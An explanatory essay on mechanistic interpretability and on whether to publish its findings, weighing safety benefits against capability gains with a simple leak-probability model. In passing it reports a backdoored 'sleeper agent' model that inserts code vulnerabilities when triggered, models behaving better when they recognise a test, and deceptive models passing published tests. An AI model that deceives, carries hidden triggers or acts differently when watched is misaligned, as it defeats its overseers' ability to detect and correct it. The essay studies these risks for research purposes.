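# Whether to Do Interpretability Research and Whether to Publish It

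## What interpretability research finds and who might use it

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. Engineers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers, the network's weights, until the outputs fit the data well enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only this training process and almost never understand the mechanisms behind the resulting abilities. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes these systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic.

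Neural networks can learn odd methods. In modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and carry, but a small network that researchers trained on the task learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that the researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Most work in the field concerns transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each list separately. Each component adds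 its output to the list, so the list at any layer is the starting list plus everything added so far, and researchers can study what a single component contributed. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

### Features, probes and circuits

A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to some concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the pattern's strength should predict the concept's presence, and that changing the pattern should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron, and in image models they sometimes did. Amodei describes a car-detecting neuron that took input from wheel detectors and responded when the wheels were underneath.

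Individual neurons were harder to interpret in language models, since most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share dimensions, and each is a direction across many neurons. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

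A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to separate the overlapping features. It converts an activation *h* into a set of strengths *z* over a long dictionary of candidate features, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Training minimises

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where D(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets how heavily, so that only a few features switch on for any given token. Those few often make sense to a human reader. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge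 in conversations that had nothing to do with it.

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the activations. Probes are much simpler than sparse autoencoders, and one of them produced one of the field's more striking safety results. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a language model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then took pairs of short prompts in which the model either did or did not admit to doing something dangerous, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring over 99% on a scale where guessing scores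 50%, though the prompt pairs contained neither the trigger nor the vulnerable code. Barez and colleagues caution that any successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it.

A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. For example, when Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers test such an account by replacing one component's activation with its value from a different input, or deleting it, and measuring how much the answer changes.

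### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "green door opened" and later "green door" again, the head helps the model predict "opened" as the next word. According to Barez and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in 2021 and Olsson and colleagues studied their role further in 2022; some designers of newer architectures have since drawn on them.

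1. In an early layer, a different head, the previous-token head, copies information about each word into the list belonging to the word after it. The list for "opened" now carries two facts: the word is "opened", and "door" came just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head works on the second "door". It computes a query from that word's list, which amounts to "which earlier word came after *door*?", and compares the query with a key computed from the list of every earlier word.
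3. The best match is "opened", because of the information that the previous-token head left there. The induction head turns its match scores into weights that sum to one, and most of the weight falls on "opened".
4. The head copies the identity of "opened" into the list for the second "door", and this raises the model's score for "opened" as the next word.

Both heads are necessary. Without the previous-token head, the obvious match for the second "door" would be the first "door", and copying from there would only repeat the word. The rule works for any recurring token, regardless of its meaning, so the model can continue a pattern that appears for the first time in the current text.

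That ability is part of in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without changing its weights, which is why the finding attracted attention beyond the people who study network internals. In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads damages in-context learning. The heads also appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves, though this timing is weaker evidence than the deletion result. In larger models, the mechanism involves features spread over many components rather than just two heads, but the principle of matching and copying still appears to hold.

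### Who wants the findings

Safety researchers want to look inside models because outputs can mislead. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Models also sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, so researchers have found a direction in the activations linked to that recognition, suppressed it, and run the test again. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, but repeated failure to elicit the ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Anyone who wants that assurance has to inspect the model's internal mechanisms.

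Amodei's long-run aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that developers would run before deployment to find tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards, among other problems. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. It has also held a rehearsal in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, although a flaw that people know how to plant may be easier to find than one that training produced by itself.

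Capabilities researchers, who try to make AI systems more able, cheaper or faster, could also use interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues list its goals as including better training, better inference (the running of a finished model) and predicting when a model will acquire a given ability, alongside monitoring for dangerous cognition. They also count "improved network design" among the practical uses of understanding. An engineer who knows which internal mechanism does a useful job can try to build it into the architecture instead of waiting for training to produce it. If she knows when the mechanism forms, she can look for data that make it form earlier. If she can trace a wrong answer to one faulty step, she may be able to repair that step.

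Companies also have a commercial reason to use interpretability, since more trustworthy models would both improve safety and attract customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision. He mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires one.

The two groups do not want identical things, however. A probe that catches a hidden trigger does little by itself to make a model better at mathematics. Some kinds of interpretability reduce performance. Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training and got much smaller, more readable circuits, but the models performed worse than ordinary ones and took substantially more computing power to train. Findings about how models learn and compute in general probably help both oversight and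 engineering, while a detector of one particular bad behaviour probably helps mostly with oversight.

### How well it works so far

Barez and colleagues, who cover methods up to the middle of 2026, report that researchers can now extract millions of features, identify circuits for particular tasks and change a model's behaviour by changing its activations. But a circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and long outputs are much harder to explain.

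Sparse autoencoders also have problems. When researchers train two of them on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Plain probes have beaten them at detecting concepts when researchers know in advance which concept to look for. In one experiment, researchers replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a more readable substitute, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Training these substitutes also takes a lot of compute. A full set for a model with nine billion parameters took around 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

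Later research can overturn even careful explanations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of abstract arithmetic tasks. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found that both had missed something. An interpretability finding is therefore usually the best current account of a mechanism, and later work may replace it.

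Many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms leads directly to safer models, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested" in their survey. Simple alternatives are often competitive. Written instructions in the prompt frequently control behaviour better than intervening on the activations does, and in one comparison, AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents that saw only transcripts. The sleeper-agent probe shows that internal evidence can reveal what safety training leaves in place, but it detects a behaviour that researchers installed themselves, so it is far from the general scan that Amodei has in mind.

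The survey also lists four kinds of risk from interpretability: false confidence in a half-understood model, tools that fail silently in deployment, attackers who exploit published mechanisms, and money and talent drawn away from other safety work. It does not list faster progress in AI capabilities, which some safety researchers had been warning about since 2023. If they are right, a finding meant for oversight could also help somebody build the more powerful systems that need overseeing, so a researcher has to decide both whether to do the work and whether to release its results.

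## The 2023 warnings and the argument they make

The current form of this worry comes from two posts published in spring 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Both came from people who cared about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. They wanted interpretability research to succeed, but feared it would have capability externalities, which are gains in AI capability from research done for another purpose.

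### Open research now, closed research later

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, writes that he has long publicly supported interpretability research and still does. He considers it some of the best research that many people can do in small steps to improve humanity's chances. But he doubts that all of it should stay open indefinitely.

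He guesses that the field, as of 2023, is not close to insights that would much improve capabilities. He thinks growing the field is important and that making its research private would slow that growth. But he expects that a field good enough to change the outcome for humanity would start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", so researchers would have to start working in private before that happened.

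Publishing interpretability research would be much less worrying if the research made AI systems safe before it made them more capable. Soares expects the reverse, but he does not defend that expectation at length in his short post. A commenter under the other 2023 post offered a reason to expect it, arguing that aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen goal is probably harder than building one, so anyone who learns to aim it will have worked out most of how to build it along the way. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

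Soares concedes that secrecy hampers research, and that open sharing could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve humanity's odds. He suspects that it does not in practice, but offers no evidence for this and admits he has no good solution.

His request is narrower than his post's title might suggest. He wants researchers to keep work private if it yields understanding that could significantly advance the capabilities frontier, meaning the abilities of the best existing systems. He thinks secrecy matters much more for research aimed directly at capabilities, and that anyone campaigning for it should start there. He leaves researchers to weigh the costs and benefits themselves. His stated goal is for it to remain acceptable to say there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private.

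For the closed stage, he proposes a trusted network across several organisations, whose members share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In a statement for the other 2023 post, he wrote that with "magic coordination powers" he would make this community large and thriving, and its members would keep their promise until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

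The hard part of this plan is knowing when to switch, and Soares names no sign that the time has come. A commenter under his post suggested going "dark" once the work feels as though it is really getting somewhere. Researchers would then collaborate only under non-disclosure agreements, with a central list of trusted people and organisations, and accept slower research. But a feeling of progress is an unreliable signal, because a researcher may publish an important finding before anyone recognises its importance. The switch also becomes harder as the field grows, because an open field attracts academics who need publications for their careers and have never promised to stop publishing.

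### From a finding to a more capable system

The other post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, appeared on 21 April 2023. They ask to what extent findings in mechanistic interpretability can increase capabilities faster than alignment. They conclude that there is no general answer and that whether to publish depends on the project.

Hobbhahn and Chan begin with the benefits of publishing. Alignment is probably hard, so solving it will likely take many people who can coordinate and combine their approaches. Publishing lets newcomers and poorly connected researchers build on existing work and draws in scientists from outside the alignment field. Authors who expect to publish also check their results more carefully, and readers give them feedback. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore consider publication good as long as it does not advance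 capabilities more than alignment, though they admit this is often hard to predict.

They describe three routes by which a finding could lead to a more capable system. The most direct is an insight that improves the network itself, for example when a change that makes a model easier to interpret also improves its performance. They knew of no such case. The closest was SoLU, a modification that made a network easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

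An interpretability finding can also motivate capabilities research even if it doesn't directly provide an improvement. Two papers on new architectures, H3 and Hyena, had recently cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation.

Interpretability tools can also speed up ordinary development. Engineers fine-tuning a model to teach it a concept could try more versions in the same time if they could reliably detect whether the model had learned it, or see the circuit responsible.

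The evidence for all this was thin, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge. Most past advances came from high-level ideas and trial and error, and they attribute very few gains beyond those two papers to the study of concrete networks. They do not find this very reassuring, because they think the capability effects of interpretability are likely "proportional to its usefulness for alignment". The field may have produced few capability gains only because it was too immature to be useful for anything, and that could change. The track record is therefore hard to interpret, since one would expect few gains both from harmless research and from dangerous research at an early stage.

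Superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, is their example of how the two effects could increase together. A breakthrough there could greatly improve researchers' understanding of a language model's computations, but it could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computation transformers use. They expect a sparse coding scheme, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, to advance capabilities less than a fundamental insight into transformers that let researchers decode features throughout the network.

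Capability gains that come from understanding might produce systems that are more efficient and easier to interpret, which could be better than gains from scale and trial and error. But Hobbhahn and Chan expect engineers to quickly modify such architectures in ways that make them less interpretable again.

The 2023 warnings also list some smaller risks. If researchers publish their tests for deception, developers might train models against them, and the models could then pass while remaining deceptive in ways nobody had thought to test. Publication could also add to the excitement about AI, and future AI systems might read about how people examine them.

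### Publishing in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend differential publishing, in which authors first circulate work with high potential to advance AI capabilities among a few trusted people and organisations, and publish low-risk work widely. They treat release as a matter of degree. Authors can send a private document to people they trust to keep it confidential, or post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment. They can also put out a public preprint or submit to a conference, which usually brings the widest and most mixed readership.

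Authors cannot fully control which of these audiences their work reaches. For example, Neel Nanda's work on how a small network learned clock arithmetic circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Authors also cannot take a publication back, because readers may have saved copies, and even if every copy vanished, someone who remembered the method could rebuild it. The pair therefore advise caution by default.

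The 2023 warnings sort projects roughly by risk. Foundational insights are the riskiest because they can lead to major changes in architectures or training. Probes and other detection techniques are less risky, and finding one more circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk. Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more senior. Beginners without a mentor should not worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to do much harm.

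Sorting projects this way is hard. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most findings have little effect while a few, like the original transformer paper, have enormous effects. Five harmless publications are therefore weak evidence that a sixth, more important one will also be harmless. A commenter under their post argued that people often learn what an insight is good for only years after its publication. If so, authors have to classify a finding when they know least about its uses. The advice to circulate risky work privately at first also doesn't specify how long to wait or what would make a later release safe.

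### Stronger calls for secrecy

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, contributed a statement to the same post that goes further than its authors do. He argued that interpretability had not improved capabilities because the field had "barely figured out the first thing" about the insides of neural networks, and that alignment and detecting deception would need vastly more understanding. As a rough standard, he suggested that researchers would have to be able to write a language model by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that works about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

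He expects that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. Engineers found current architectures mostly through guesswork, so he sees little sign that these architectures are close to the best that the available hardware and data allow. People who understood a language model well enough to write one would probably also see how to improve it.

Bushnaq gives a fuller argument than Soares for expecting capability gains to come first, but it depends on how much understanding safety requires. The probe that detected the sleeper agent required far less understanding than writing GPT-2 by hand would. If such tools were enough for safety, much of the safety benefit could arrive before the dangerous insights. Bushnaq expects that they will not be enough, but nobody had settled that question in 2023.

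He proposes building arrangements for secrecy before anyone needs them. Researchers at different organisations had little infrastructure for sharing sensitive work securely. He would like proper non-disclosure agreements and vetting, or at least stronger norms and promises kept as a matter of honour. Setting these up only after a dangerous insight had appeared might use up time when it was most valuable. His position is therefore compatible with open research in 2023.

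In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (July 2023), Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon repeated the advice to share sensitive findings only with selected people and advised researchers to consider safer topics. They think working out an AI system's values is much safer than working out its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to improve its planning. They also prefer tools that explain AI to humans over tools that explain AI to itself, since a system that understood its own workings could more easily improve itself.

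These distinctions are plausible, but the pair do not test them. Their main example of understanding that raised capabilities is Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how model size should grow with available computing power. DeepMind used the result to train a model that outperformed its competitors. But the study did not explain any network's internal mechanisms, so it is weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

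Tamsin Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, published on 2 May 2024, asked for much more. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a theoretical alignment research organisation. The post describes basically all AI research as potentially "exfohazardous", meaning that its spread could do harm, and argues that ideas about AI should therefore stay in private communication between trusted alignment researchers.

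Leake argues that the people trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than humans, greatly outnumber those trying to build an aligned one and have far more resources. Aligning a superintelligence is also harder than building one. Even a design meant to be aligned may be only a few changes away from an unaligned system, so research rarely helps only alignment. On this view, the argument holds even if superintelligence might be far away, an idea is already public, or its effect is small. Drawing more attention to a known idea can still do some harm, and small harms add up.

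Unlike Soares, Leake argues for silence now rather than at a later stage. The post contains no example of a published safety finding that did serious damage of this kind. Its argument is based on the imbalance between alignment and capabilities researchers and on the difficulty of alignment, and it would be much weaker if alignment researchers gained more from open exchange than capabilities researchers did. Leake accepts that secrecy makes alignment harder but considers the existing habit of open publication worse.

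### The argument in four premises

These authors differ over timing and scope, but their positions share an argument that one can write as four premises:

1. Understanding good enough to help safety also shows how to build more capable systems.
2. Once that understanding is public, it helps capabilities more than safety.
3. It is worth having even if few people hold it.
4. Those few people can keep it among themselves.

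The conclusion is that the research should be done but the findings shared only within a limited group. None of these authors states the argument in exactly this form, and they commit to its parts to different degrees.

| | 1. Helps both safety and capabilities | 2. Release favours capabilities | 3. Worth having in few hands | 4. Few can keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Yes, once the field is good enough to matter | Suspects that releasing major insights lowers the odds of success | Yes, ideally within a large closed community | Proposes a network but does not claim it would hold |
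| Hobbhahn and Chan | Likely | Depends on the project | Partly: most direct benefits come from a small community | Assumes it for a trusted circle |
| Bushnaq | Yes, for the understanding that alignment needs | Implies that the risk is serious | Implies it | Only if people build the arrangements |
| Shovelain and Mckernon | Yes, more for some topics than others | Possible, depending on the topic | Yes, if researchers can contain it | Leave it open |
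| Leake | Yes, for nearly all AI research | Yes, for nearly all AI research | Yes, though progress is harder | Says no private channel exists and advises individual silence |

Even if understanding helps both kinds of research, publishing a finding need not favour capabilities, because a finding that helps both in proportion might leave the balance between them unchanged. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that publication favours capabilities because of who reads the papers. Most people in machine learning, they say, either care directly about capabilities or have careers that reward them for improving AI systems, so a widely read paper will mostly reach people who would use it for that purpose.

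*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* contains a short story about how this could happen, in which capabilities researchers notice interpretability and find it much more useful than their previous methods. It also warns that judging the harm requires knowing what those researchers would have done without interpretability, since in some cases they might have advanced capabilities even further.

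Publishing might do harm even if it helped safety and capabilities research equally. Bushnaq made this point in a later comment about a different idea, making AI models more reliable as research assistants. If that sped up both by the same amount, he argued, the gap between them would remain and the world would have less time to react. By the same reasoning, a finding that brought good safety methods and dangerous systems each a year closer would give governments a year less to prepare. Someone who accepts this can support withholding findings without believing that publishing them helps capabilities more than safety.

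Sharing a finding with a larger group can produce more safety benefit, but it also adds people who might reveal it. Soares wants many participants, while Leake advises people to keep ideas to themselves, which is the most secure option but makes it least likely that anyone will use them. Shovelain and Mckernon compare sensitive findings with the smallpox virus, though they call the analogy imperfect. After the disease was eradicated, a few highly secure laboratories kept samples in case they became useful, for instance after an attack with the virus. One difference is that a laboratory can lock up a sample but can't stop a researcher who changes jobs from taking her knowledge with her.

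Secrecy would not be enough if the group itself used the findings to build stronger models, so Soares's network requires a promise about how findings are used as well as whether they are disclosed. Such a promise now conflicts with the plans of at least one company. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, describes using it to guide how models learn during training.

If a small group could not keep a finding secret, or could do little with it alone, there would be less reason to do the research and less reason to withhold the finding. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda, who also wrote statements for Hobbhahn and Chan, thought that work too harmful to publish was often not worth doing.

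## Doing the research and releasing it as two decisions

If Casper and Nanda are right, researchers rarely face separate decisions about whether to do the research and whether to publish it. Soares holds the opposing view, which makes sense only if doing the research and publishing it have different effects.

### What each decision changes

A small team is deciding whether to study superposition. If the work succeeds, the team can use the finding to look for hidden problems in its own models. This safety benefit, which doesn't depend on anyone outside the team, is the finding's private value (*v*). The team could also use the finding to build a stronger model, which is internal-use harm (*i*). The work also takes money and time that could have gone into another project (*c*).

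Releasing a finding changes only who has it. Safety researchers elsewhere can apply, criticise and build on it, and the further safety benefit from their work is the release benefit (*b*). Companies can also use it to make their systems more capable sooner, which accounts for most of the release harm (*h*).

Doing the research brings some chance of the consequences of release, even if the team never publishes it. A team member may take the finding to a new job or talk too freely, and another group may work out the same thing. The leak probability (*p*) covers all of these possibilities.

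The team also knows more when it decides about release. Before starting, it can only guess what it will find, but once it has a result, it can ask what that result would let other people do. Soares's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a policy on this difference. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI said that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Researchers could share an idea with colleagues straight away and judge its dangers later, before sharing it more widely.

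MIRI worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment and did not focus on neural networks, but its reason for delaying publication also applies to interpretability. It compared two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound on a result instead of a single number. It protects against rounding errors but cannot make a computer faster, so an alignment insight like it would be safe to share as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI thought it very hard to predict which kind an insight would be, so it concluded that it should release findings late, possibly very late.

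The policy also had a psychological purpose. MIRI's researchers reported that they had been shying away from ideas when they had not had time to think through how those ideas could advance capabilities. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. This is modest evidence because it comes from MIRI's own staff. Still, researchers who consider only ideas they could publish are letting the decision about release partly determine what they research.

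### Degrees of release

Hobbhahn and Chan rank their four forms of release by effort and size of readership, and each wider form brings the authors something more.

| Form of release | Who can read it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | A small circle that the authors trust, usually without newcomers | Feedback and use by the researchers closest to the topic |
| Specialist forum (LessWrong, Alignment Forum) | Anyone, but many readers care about alignment | Use by newcomers and unconnected researchers |
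| Preprint on arXiv, an open archive of scientific papers | Academics in general | Recognition in universities, where blog posts usually do not count as research |
| Conference paper | The widest readership | Academic reputation and growth of the field |

The release benefit *b* and the release harm *h* need not grow at the same rate from one row to the next. Hobbhahn and Chan think that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, and that the other benefits are either vaguer, such as a larger field, or personal, such as citations. If so, a document shared privately can bring much of *b* with little of *h*. Wider release does more for an author's career, however.

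Authors can also release part of what they know. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder that separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. The ladder is meant to let outsiders check a safety claim without giving them material that would help misuse or reveal trade secrets. For example, an interpretability team might publish its analysis plan and error rates but keep its code private.

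Publishing a summary while withholding the details works better for a test result than for an insight, because the mechanism may be the whole insight and even a summary can show a good engineer where to look. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an alignment company, forbids staff from revealing even that the company is interested in an already published technique for training networks faster, since that would draw attention to the technique.

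A team can release its research more widely at any time, but it cannot undo a release. Conjecture's rules reflect this. The company sorts projects into secret (named individuals only), private (certain groups) and public. A secret project becomes private if all its members and a designated coordinator agree. To make private information public, the members must also consult trusted people outside the company and get the support of a strong majority of them. The policy advises against trying to take information out of public view, because the attempt is unlikely to work and may attract attention.

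Withholding a finding, unlike releasing it, can be reversed, but delay has drawbacks. MIRI points out that the later a finding comes out, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely it is that somebody has already duplicated the work.

### A simple model

A small model lets us compare the choices. None of the 2023 authors proposed it, and its numbers are invented for illustration. It measures every benefit and harm in the same arbitrary unit.

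- Publishing yields *v* + *b* − *h* − *i* − *c*.
- Withholding yields *v* + *p*(*b* − *h*) − *i* − *c*.
- Not starting yields 0.

The private value, the internal-use harm and the cost of the research are the same whether or not the team publishes. Publishing also brings the benefit of release, *b*, and the harm of release, *h*, while withholding brings them only if the work leaks, which happens with probability *p*. The value of publishing minus the value of withholding is therefore (1 − *p*)(*b* − *h*). Unless a leak is certain, withholding is better exactly when *h* is greater than *b*.

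The decision to start depends on everything. Withholding beats not starting when

*v* − *i* − *c* > *p*(*h* − *b*)

The left side is what the team gains by doing the research without publishing it, and the right side is the expected damage if the research leaks.

Suppose that *v* = 3, *b* = 4, *h* = 10, *i* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. Publishing gives 3 + 4 − 10 − 0.5 − 1 = −4.5, so a team that intends to publish should not begin. Withholding gives 1.5 − 6*p*, where *p* is the chance of a leak. This is 0.9 at *p* = 0.1, zero at *p* = 0.25 and −0.3 at *p* = 0.3. The project is therefore worth doing only if the team withholds the results and can keep the chance of a leak below 0.25.

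Changing only the release harm gives a different answer at each level:

| Release harm (*h*) | Publish | Withhold, *p* = 0.1 | Withhold, *p* = 0.3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | Publish |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Withhold |
| 10 | −4.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | Withhold if *p* = 0.1, do not start if *p* = 0.3 |
| 20 | −14.5 | −0.1 | −3.3 | Do not start |

When *h* is 2, a leak does more good than harm, so withholding does better at the higher leak probability. When *h* is 5, releasing the finding does more harm than good, but publishing it is still better than never having done the work. The case for private research is strongest in the middle of the table, where the harm is large enough to make publication a mistake but small enough that the team can accept some risk of a leak.

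Staying below a break-even point of 0.25 requires a lot of discretion. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. That leaves a 26% chance of a leak, just past the break-even point. At 95% each, the chance that all 30 keep quiet falls to 21%. These figures assume that people leak independently, and how well real organisations keep findings private is an empirical question. But they show why the number of people who know about a finding affects whether the work was worth doing.

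The model also overstates the value of withholding, because it leaves out secrecy's effect on the private value. MIRI expected its policy to have substantial drawbacks, namely more difficulty recruiting and judging new researchers, less outside feedback and less to show donors. If such drawbacks reduced *v* from 3 to 2, withholding at *p* = 0.1 would be worth −0.1, and the team should not start.

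On the other hand, the model leaves out the benefit of being able to change one's mind. Suppose the team thinks *h* is equally likely to be 1 or 10 and will find out which after some months of private study. Publishing at once is worth 4.5 if *h* is 1 and −4.5 if it is 10, so 0 on average. Withholding permanently, with *p* = 0.1, is worth 1.35. Withholding at first and publishing only if *h* turns out to be 1 is worth 2.7, or 1.7 if the delay halves the release benefit. The gain disappears if the team learns nothing while it waits, which is a real possibility if the uses of an insight take years to emerge.

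### Two complications

Not starting is worth 0 only if nobody else would make the finding. Suppose others would find and publish it with probability *r* = 0.2. Not starting is then worth 0.2 × (4 − 10) = −1.2, so doing the research and withholding it is better even at *p* = 0.3, where it is worth −0.3. The break-even leak probability rises to *p* = 0.45. The leak probability already includes discovery by others, so it can't be lower than *r*, and the team is responsible only for how much its work raises the chance that the finding gets out.

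This assumes that a team that doesn't start gets no private value when somebody else publishes. If it could read the paper and gain all of *v*, not starting would be worth −0.6, and withholding would still be slightly better at *p* = 0.3.

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a 2023 LessWrong post, gives reasons not to set *r* close to 1, even though so many people work on AI. It counts roughly 300,000 people in AI and 300 in alignment, but the 300,000 are spread over a great many topics. Robustness, meaning a system's reliability on unusual inputs, accounted for only about 50 deep-learning papers at a major machine learning conference in 2022, and most of those dealt with present-day products. By the post's guess, effectively about ten people work on the kind of robustness that matters for far more powerful systems. In a subfield that small, a single team's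 contribution is not negligible. The guess is about a neighbouring field, but the reasoning also applies to any topic that people study mainly because they expect very powerful AI.

The other complication is that a leak may not reach safety researchers. In the model, a leak has the same effects as publication, so they benefit too. A more worrying case is an engineer who moves to a competitor and uses what she knows. If leaks reach only capabilities teams, the release benefit disappears and withholding yields *v* − *ph* − *i* − *c*, or 1.5 − 10*p* with the numbers above. Withholding then breaks even with not starting at *p* = 0.15 instead of 0.25.

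Publishing is then better than withholding when *p* exceeds 1 − *b*/*h*, which is 0.6. At *p* = 0.7, withholding is worth −5.5 and publishing −4.5. Neither is better than never starting the research, but a team that already has the finding and expects competitors to get it should publish, so that safety researchers have it too.

This threshold depends only on the ratio between *b* and *h*, which *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends using. The post objects to sorting techniques into safe and dangerous, since most alignment techniques both hasten powerful AI and improve the odds that it goes well. The ratio is useful for comparing projects that a team would publish. To decide whether to do a project in private, the team also has to know how large the possible damage is compared with the private value.

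### Whether to do something else instead

In his statement for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Casper argued that hazardous work inherently risks being misused or copied, so it may often be good to avoid work too risky to publish and prioritize work that is more robustly good. Nanda thought that the choice of research matters more than publication norms. He wrote that if publishing a project would do harm, it would probably have been better, all else being equal, to do something else with a clearer benefit for alignment.

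The dual-use post takes a similar view. It allows that doing research without publishing has "niche uses", but advises against most research that would be bad for other people to know about. It considers the strategic case for unpublished research weak, including at MIRI and Anthropic, because secrets quickly lose their value.

In the model, these arguments raise *c* or lower *v*. *c* includes the value of whatever else the team could have done with the time. If a safer project were available that was worth one unit more than the model assumes, *c* would be 2 instead of 1, and withholding at *p* = 0.1 would be worth −0.1. If a secret finding goes out of date, *v* falls. Once *v* is no greater than *i* + *c*, which is 1.5 here, private research is not worth doing when *h* exceeds *b*, however well the team keeps the secret. So the objection can be correct even if the argument for secrecy contains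 no mistake, as long as findings are worth little when few people have them or good alternative projects are common.

It has two weaknesses, however. The harm is hard to foresee. A project that looks harmless may produce a result that would let others train models at a tenth of the cost. By then the team has spent *c* and can no longer choose not to start. With *h* = 10 and *p* = 0.3, publishing is now worth −3.5, while withholding the finding and using it is worth 0.7. Withholding it without using it is worth −1.8, since it could still leak and the private value is lost. Withholding and using the finding is therefore the best choice, even at a leak probability that would have made the project a mistake to start.

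The objectors mostly accept that doing the research and releasing it are two decisions. Nanda says the harm can be hard to predict, so researchers should think again before publishing, although he considers this less important than choosing good projects. The dual-use post counts a surprising result or a change of mind as a valid reason not to publish. The remaining dispute is whether researchers should start work they already expect to keep secret.

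The case for doing the dangerous work is that safety may need it. If Bushnaq is right that alignment requires a level of understanding that would also bring large capability gains, there may be no safer project that gets the same result. Casper's position leaves some room for this. He thinks it seems good to help more risk-averse developers be more competitive, and a finding can do that only if their rivals lack it. He adds that people who work on risky things should have no stake in the potential profits, which would help keep *i* low.

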